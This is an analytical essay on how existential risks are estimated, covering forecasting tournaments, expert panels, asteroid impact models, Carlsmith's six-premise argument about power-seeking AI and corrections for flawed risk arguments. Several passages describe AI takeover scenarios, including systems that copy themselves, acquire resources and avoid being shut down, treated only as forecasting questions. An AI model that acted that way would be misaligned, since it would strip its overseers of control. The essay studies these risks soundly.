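From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change answered 59 questions, many of them for several dates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and participants debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. In a fourth stage, they could revise their forecasts one last time.

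The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon and for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about dates after 2030, they paid participants for predicting one another's answers. They hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill with probabilities would combine, and that the two groups would reach similar estimates.

They didn't. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for extinction caused by AI:

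| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts divided by superforecasters | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The gap between the two groups is widest in 2100 when measured in percentage points, but widest in 2030 when measured as a ratio. The medians also imply that the experts saw the greatest danger in the next few decades, while the superforecasters saw it later. The experts' median rises by about 0.054 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and by 0.038 a year after that, while the superforecasters' median rises by only 0.0015 a year before 2050 and by 0.007 a year afterwards.

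The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were much closer where past data existed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that both groups gave nearly the same forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. The experts put the chance of a major natural plague by 2100 at 8%, and the superforecasters put it at 4%. The groups disagreed more about events with no precedent, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

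### The spread inside each group

Members of each group disagreed more than the medians suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of the experts were below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave estimates of 1% or lower, but their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate.

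Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, pooled all participants' answers and expressed them as yearly risks. For extinction from AI, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th. The corresponding total risk by 2100 ranges from about one in a million to 37%. For nuclear extinction, the ratio between the two percentiles of yearly risk was 5,760.

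Seven of the 163 people who answered the AI question put the risk at exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low" and leaves them out. Summaries of the remaining answers still vary widely with the averaging method. The ordinary mean of the yearly risks is 22 times the geometric mean, a larger gap than the one between the experts' and superforecasters' medians for 2100. Any figure quoted as "the tournament's estimate" therefore depends more on the averaging method than on which group one trusts.

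### Worldview, selection and noise

People may give different numbers because they hold different views of the world. The organisers may also have recruited people whose views were unusual. Each answer may also be partly noise, in that the same person might write 0.5% on Monday and 2% on Friday without having learned anything in between.

A difference in worldview is a real disagreement that evidence might one day settle. How a group is selected can make its median a poor guide to what other experts think, even though selection doesn't change anyone's view. Averaging many answers removes most of the noise.

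To measure the noise, researchers would have to ask the same people again without showing them their old answers. Write each answer, in log-odds, as

x = m + d + n

where m is the group average, d is the person's lasting distance from it and n is that day's random error. If these are unrelated, the spread of answers on one day has a variance of Var(d) + Var(n). When a person answers twice, d cancels out of the difference, so the variance of the change is 2 × Var(n). The tournament's own revisions can't supply this figure, because a participant could simply leave the old number standing.

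Most of the experts' spread is probably lasting disagreement rather than day-to-day noise. The range from 0.25% to 12% is 4.0 units wide in log-odds, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 if the experts' answers followed a bell curve. If an expert's odds typically varied from day to day by a factor of 2.7, which is one unit, that noise would explain only 11% of the variance. To explain half, the odds would have to vary by a factor of about eight. I am less sure of this for the lowest answers, since a superforecaster who thinks the risk is negligible may have no settled preference between one in a million and one in a billion.

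Two findings suggest lasting differences between forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which independent random errors would not produce. The institute also asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates.

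Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that the correlation across topics may come from a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. It could also come from habits in how people use the scale, because someone who never writes a number below 1% will look worried about everything. Such a habit would be stable but carry no information about AI. The stability of people's estimates is evidence against random noise, but it doesn't show that the estimates match the actual danger.

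The groups' median forecasts for nuclear extinction are also consistent with a general difference between them. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, the experts' median was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%. The experts' figure is about 7.4 times as high, close to the factor of 8 for AI.

### Who took part

Philip Tetlock's team advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members consider existential risk a priority. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

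This could matter a lot in an extreme case. Suppose the 42% also holds for the 29 AI experts, which makes 12 people, and that these 12 gave the highest answers. Without them, the median would fall from 3% to the ninth-lowest of the original answers, which is just above 0.25%, and the gap with the superforecasters would disappear. The real effect must be smaller, since some of the 12 surely gave ordinary answers, but the published medians don't rule out a large one.

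The nuclear figures suggest that selection is not the whole explanation. Toby Ord, who is prominent in the movement, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The experts gave a higher figure, 0.55%, for extinction alone, which should be less likely than existential catastrophe in general. Recruiting people who think like Ord would have lowered the experts' figure.

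Dropout narrowed the pool of experts further. About 51% left before the end, compared with only 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament.

Larger surveys have a similar problem. According to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the research group AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors of AI papers to its latest survey, and about 10% replied. In December 2024, respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. If worried researchers were twice as likely to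 reply as the others, the share giving 10% or more among everyone invited would be about 34%, and the median would be lower.

### What the two sides disagreed about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder and people in effective altruism. The question covered both extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.

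The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate did not cause all of even this small movement, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

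Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The researchers then looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best one was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the expected gap after learning the answer was 21.5 percentage points, down from 22.7.

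A yes to that question would have raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But they thought a yes had only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn little from the question. The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in controlling AI systems, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power.

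Both sides thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps.

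The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for people. Some of these outcomes would not be existential catastrophes, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement.

A survey after the main tournament shows a similar pattern with a simpler question. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts gave 2%. Assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, the medians were 1% and 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. Much of the disagreement is about when the danger comes, since the ratio between the medians falls from about nine to six when both groups assume the technology exists, and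 to a little over two when the deadline is also extended by a century.

### The first scores

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 questions, out of 172 by its count, that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields scored almost equally. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

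Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was weakly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend.

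Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

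Language models improved much faster than expected, which explains all four outcomes. Together, the outcomes are therefore little stronger as evidence than a single surprise, which would favour the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the outcomes as independent.

The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In all these cases the experts predicted faster technical change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less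 accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may reflect that general expectation as much as knowledge of AI.

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the gold medal and the benchmark results together suggest that their skill in geopolitics carried over only partly to AI, even three years ahead. The 2.3% forecast alone doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated on small probabilities, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. An experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023 had already found that superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

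### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that short-term skill doesn't carry over, for two reasons.

One is that the participants were all fairly good. Suppose accuracy and estimated risk have a correlation r in a wide population, and the tournament's participants vary in skill by only a fraction u of the normal amount. The correlation among them will then be

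r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.4 and u is one half, r′ is 0.21. The other reason is that 38 questions measure skill poorly, especially when many are easy and several depend on the same trend. Measurement error multiplies the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With illustrative reliabilities of 0.3 for the accuracy score and 0.8 for the risk estimate, 0.21 becomes 0.10. Among 169 people, chance alone will produce correlations up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the test would probably miss a relationship that was quite substantial in the wider population.

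In the public sample, where skill varied more, the more accurate members did tend to give lower estimates of existential risk. But carelessness could produce this result without any skill carrying over, because people who type the first number that occurs to them will do badly on ordinary questions and also give high estimates, such as 5%, for extinction.

A more basic difficulty is that skill could carry over without producing the correlation the institute looked for. It correlated short-term accuracy with the level of the risk estimates, since nobody can yet measure whether those estimates are right. Suppose the true risk is 1%, good forecasters answer between 0.5% and 2%, and poor ones answer anywhere from 0.01% to 50%, too low as often as too high. Skill has carried over very well in this example, and the good forecasters' estimates are less spread out, but accuracy has no correlation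 with the level of the estimates. It would be better to test whether the most accurate participants agree with one another more closely than the least accurate do, although even close agreement could come from a shared mistake.

The null result rules out a very strong link between accuracy and pessimism among these participants. Neither side can use the scores to claim that the better forecasters agree with it. The defence of intuitive estimates relies on track records, so it requires a positive result, which these scores don't provide.

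More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one.

### Extreme only at long range

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people would be. The article attributes this to people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and feeling freer to do so when no result will embarrass them soon. That would also explain why four months of argument changed so few people's minds, which would be strange if everyone had weighed the evidence impartially.

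The pattern can also be explained without bias. Someone who expected AI to become dangerous only once it surpassed humans had no reason in 2022 to disagree with a sceptic about the next year's benchmarks, even if their long-range forecasts were very different. The long wait for feedback also protects sceptics, since a forecast of 0.0001% will not embarrass them any sooner than a high forecast would embarrass someone else. The overestimates of other people's worry are better evidence of bias, though they may arise only because worried people mostly talk to each other.

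### Newer panels

The closest thing to a repeat is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Introducing LEAP* as a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave a slightly higher chance, 70%.

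The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 5%, while the tournament's AI experts had said 12% in 2022. LEAP asked different people and worded the question differently, so the drop does not show that experts have become less worried. Surveying a less selected group of experts could produce the same drop.

The median LEAP expert put the catastrophe risk at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. Near-term evidence could therefore change individual estimates a lot. But it may not reduce the disagreement, since sceptics and worriers may both raise their estimates and stay just as far apart.

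Different definitions can also make similar views look like disagreement. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts, run by MIT researchers, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by the same date at 0.3%. But the MIT panel counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, while LEAP's definition required the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

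LEAP has begun to repeat questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute asked the panel again about AI's effect on society by 2040, a question from the first round in 2025. If it also repeats questions about catastrophic risks, soon enough that little news comes out in between, it could separate lasting disagreement from noise.

AI systems offer another way to study whether forecasting skill carries over. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of ordinary questions. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading models gave a median 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the LEAP experts' figure. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These forecasts are not independent, because the models have presumably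 learned from the same published debate, including the tournament's results.

Researchers can vary the type of question they give AI forecasters and measure how quickly accuracy falls. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the institute had found that models were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, than at ordinary ones. The institute is now preparing a benchmark to measure that gap in current models.

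## What a formal model adds and where it still relies on judgement

The more data constrain a formal model's inputs, the less the model relies on judgement. Data constrain those inputs tightly for asteroid impacts but very little for an AI takeover.

### Asteroid impacts

Astronomers estimate how many asteroids of a given size come near Earth, including those that telescopes have missed, and multiply by the chance that each one will hit. According to *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a population model, 830 near-Earth asteroids are more than a kilometre wide, give or take 60. Each has roughly two chances in a billion of hitting Earth in a given year. That makes about 1.6 impacts per million years, or one every 570,000 to 660,000 years.

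Smaller impacts happen often enough to observe, so they provide a check on the method. Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, reports that impact frequency follows a power law, in which each doubling in size makes impacts rarer by a roughly constant factor. Objects a few metres wide explode in the atmosphere several times a year. One the size of the Chelyabinsk meteor, which injured more than a thousand people in Russia in 2013, arrives about every 50 years. The chance of an impact in any given year by an asteroid about ten kilometres wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, is roughly one in 100 million.

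Some of the estimates differ by a factor of two to four, which is far too little to confuse 1% with 0.01%. For asteroids wider than 140 metres, *NEOMOD 3* implies between 4.2 and 5.2 impacts per 100,000 years. Its predecessor, *NEOMOD 2* (2023), gives about the same rate, with a 4.5% chance of an impact this millennium. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives 9.1 per 100,000 years, but its calculation produced only three impactors, and with two the figure would have been 6.0. For objects wider than ten metres, *NEOMOD 3* predicts an impact every 40 years or so, while observed fireballs suggest one every ten.

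The damage is harder to calculate than the number of impacts. Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who published the first quantitative assessment in 1994, based their estimates for smaller asteroids on the effects of nuclear weapons. That method doesn't work for larger ones, which could change the planet's climate. So Chapman and Morrison placed the threshold for a global catastrophe somewhere between 0.5 and 3 kilometres, and assumed that any asteroid above that threshold would kill a quarter of the world's population.

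Interpolating between the *NEOMOD 3* figures gives one impact above 0.5 kilometres about every 190,000 years, and one above 3 kilometres about every nine million years. The choice of threshold changes the estimated frequency by a factor of about 50, while the count of kilometre-wide asteroids is uncertain by only about 7%. Boslough adds that newer simulations suggest a lower threshold than experts used to assume. A Space.com article, *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)*, puts a 600-metre asteroid close to the threshold.

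An impact that killed a quarter of humanity would also fall short of extinction. Estimating existential risk from impacts requires judging whether people could deflect the asteroid and whether the survivors would recover. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are no reliable data on the chance of deflection.

But these judgements are probabilities, so multiplying by them cannot raise the result. If nothing smaller than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs could end humanity, the risk is at most about one in a million per century, however wrong the other judgements are. If an asteroid one kilometre across could do it, the risk is at most about one in 6,000. The current risk is probably lower, because astronomers have found most of the large asteroids. Boslough estimates that the surveys may have cut the assessed likelihood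 of a global or continental catastrophe tenfold.

Extrapolation is much less reliable when nobody has observed anything close to the size in question. titotal describes a data set of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls also follow a power law. Extending the line to the entire human race gives a three in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure very seriously. The line fits the data over three orders of magnitude and would have to hold for seven more. Across those seven, changing the slope by only 0.1 changes the answer by a factor of five, and the slope varied between 1.5 and 3 during the 50 years of data. Asteroid estimates require much less extrapolation, since astronomers can see asteroids several kilometres wide without waiting for one to hit.

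### Carlsmith's six premises

There are no small AI takeovers to count, and no physical limit constrains the probability of one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated this probability by splitting the event into six claims about what will happen by 2070. The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of how power works. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true.

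| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
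| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic is exact, but every input is an intuitive estimate. Carlsmith bases his 65% for the first premise on investigations of AI progress by his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and on expert and personal opinion. He gives disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He says he hasn't thought very much about the 95%.

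Carlsmith calls the result highly unstable. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this doesn't give new values for the premises, so the published calculation no longer explains his estimate. Raising the two 40% figures to 56% would roughly double the product, but so would many other changes, and readers can't tell which he had in mind.

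### How the number of steps affects the answer

Carlsmith warns that the number of premises can affect the result. People are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the product. If someone never assigns a probability above 90%, ten practically certain steps will multiply to about 35% at most.

The bias reverses if the model lists what has to go right, because the cautious person's reluctance to say 99% then raises the estimated risk instead of lowering it. Suppose humanity survives only if six safeguards all hold, and the same person gives each of them 90%. The chance of survival is then 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

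As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference. Using fewer steps can also hide how many things have to happen.

Forecasters can also struggle to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and assumed a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that the estimate had been far too low. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the links between stages, since a candidate who has survived several is probably stronger than he looked at the start.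 Chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90% would have multiplied to 14%.

### Treating the inputs as uncertain

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist argued that single values for the premises hide how lopsided the uncertainty is. The economist asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps. This version assumed that advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. A simulation then combined the answers:

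1. For each of the six steps, pick one respondent's answer at random.
2. Multiply the six answers to get one possible value for the risk.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and look at the spread of results.

Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The results cluster at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise the product.

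The economist summarised the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Applied to the odds and converted back, it gave a risk of 1.6%. Other ways of summarising the same survey gave very different figures:

| Method | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ask people directly for the overall risk | 23.2% |
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
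| Simulate, then take the ordinary mean | about 9.7% |
| Simulate, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

The 18.7% uses geometric means of odds for the individual steps, and answers close to 100% pull these averages up. Multiplying the ordinary means gives about 9.7%, as does the simulation. The highest figure is more than 14 times the lowest, although all the figures are based on the same respondents' opinions.

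The main objection to the 1.6% is that a geometric mean does not give the probability of the event. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two urns a ball is drawn from. Each urn holds 1,000 balls, of which 400 are black in one urn and only one is black in the other. Over many rounds, about 20% of the balls drawn will be black. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5%, and anyone who sold bets on black at that price would quickly lose money.

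The economist describes the results as worlds we might live in, and they fail the same test. If 5% of those worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, which is more than 1.6%. The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way to pool several people's opinions about one question. But then the spread of results describes disagreement between people, and doesn't show that we probably live in a low-risk world.

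Mixing respondents' answers also ignores any correlation between one person's answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of two steps and a pessimist gives 90% for each. Their totals are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Picking the answer for each step separately also pairs 10% with 90%, which lowers the average to 25%. The economist acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to such correlations. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who were worried about one risk tended to be worried about others, so correlated answers across the steps of a single risk would be unsurprising.

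The survey also relies on Carlsmith's assumption that catastrophe requires every step in one chain. The economist searched for other models with explicit probabilities and found only ten reviews in which the reviewers had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's model. Merging some of the steps made very low results rarer but barely changed the geometric mean. Merging steps doesn't test the effect of several separate routes to catastrophe, which would add to the risk.

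The argument for looking at the whole distribution holds despite these objections. An average estimate of 10% might mean that everyone thinks the danger is moderate, or that most people think it is tiny and a few think it is enormous. The simulation shows how much of the average comes from the few high results, which can't be seen from a single figure.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A model can also be wrong in ways that its own calculation leaves out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is unsound, and these cases don't overlap, so

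P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A report that calculates the risk supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

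P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001

which is just over one in a million. The calculation in the report contributes about a thousandth of the total, and the readers' judgement contributes the rest. If the scientists refined their work and lowered the figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. So even someone who trusts only derived numbers needs judgement to use this one.

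Ord and colleagues give some evidence of how likely a flaw is. A statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. A flaw can lie in the calculations, in the model or in the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, putting it at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

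Finding a value for P(X|not A) is much harder. With the same report and the same one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the total depends almost entirely on this guess:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Many flaws would make little difference to the danger. An arithmetic error might mean that the true figure is two in a billion, and a bad argument for safety can still reach a true conclusion. Retraction rates don't measure how much a flaw changes the danger.

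The correction matters less for larger estimates. If the report's estimate had been 10%, the same chance of a flaw would have changed the total by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The correction also matters less when separate evidence puts an upper limit on the risk. If no asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs has hit Earth in the 66 million years since, the yearly chance is unlikely to exceed about one in 22 million, even if astronomers have made a serious mistake in their counts. A one in a thousand chance of such a mistake would then raise their estimate of one in 100 million by less than half a percent.

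Ord and colleagues also consider that their own argument may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the corrected figure of one in a million is right. The average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Particle colliders and upper bounds

Particle colliders were the test case for the formula. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, or the earlier Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or stars.

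Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the risk from strangelets at the New York collider below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is far higher than the stated risk.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the wider safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The same caution applies less strongly to the lack of giant impacts since the dinosaurs, because mammals survived the last one.

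In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) also objected that the observations behind the New York figures gave upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. If strangelets were more dangerous than a certain level, astronomers should have seen the effects, and they haven't. This rules out higher risks but doesn't distinguish a risk just below the bound from the zero risk that current theory predicts. A forecaster's record of 300 events that never happened has the same limitation.

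Dar and colleagues made this mistake themselves. They put an upper bound of one in 50 million on the risk over the collider's planned ten-year life, and wrote that it was therefore safe to run the machine for 500 million years. If the true risk equalled the bound, running it for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

The bounds also depended on judgement. Busza and colleagues derived theirs from the survival of the Moon, and their results ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 billion over ten years, depending on what they assumed about how strangelets form and behave. Kent advised asking whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were exactly at the bound. With six billion people alive, Dar's bound of one in 50 million would mean 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

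Using several independent arguments can reduce the dependence on any one of them. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider this much stronger than a single argument, but they didn't think it settled whether the collider was safe. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the case were only one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for being that confident without further argument.

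People can also trust a probability because they wrongly believe it was calculated. Before the first atomic bomb tests, physicists at Los Alamos examined whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found convincing reasons why it could not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said years later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the Los Alamos analysis that would yield such a figure. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up.

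### Disputing a model one step at a time

Carlsmith's inputs are guesses too, but he published them, so a critic can reject one and keep the others, which would be impossible if he had published only "5%". For example, he gave his first premise a probability of 65%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI will outperform humans at every economically valuable task, which is a higher bar than Carlsmith's. A reader who now considers the premise practically certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. Treating the incentives as certain too raises it to 9.9%, close to Carlsmith's later figure, though he may have reached that figure differently.

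(Growiec and Prettner's own model addresses a different question, which is how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. They conclude that even a low risk would justify large investments in safety. A model like this can show what follows from a probability of extinction without showing what that probability is.)

Separate steps also help to locate disagreements. In the economist's survey, the answers of the self-described experts multiply to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. They differ most on whether a misaligned AI that gained some power would go on to disempower humanity, where the experts' average was 76% and the whole group's was 57%. The economist attributes almost all of the gap in the totals to this step. Its share is a little over 60% on a logarithmic scale, which is more suitable because the steps are multiplied.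 That is still enough to suggest that the two groups should discuss this step first.

Splitting an event into steps might help people distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%. If an event requires six equally likely steps, its probability is about 1% when each step has a probability of 46%, and about 0.01% when each has a probability of 22%. Superforecasters can distinguish 46% from 22% on ordinary questions, so a model replaces one unfamiliar judgement with several that look more familiar. But these steps are conditional claims about events decades away, and the forecasters' skill may not carry over to them.

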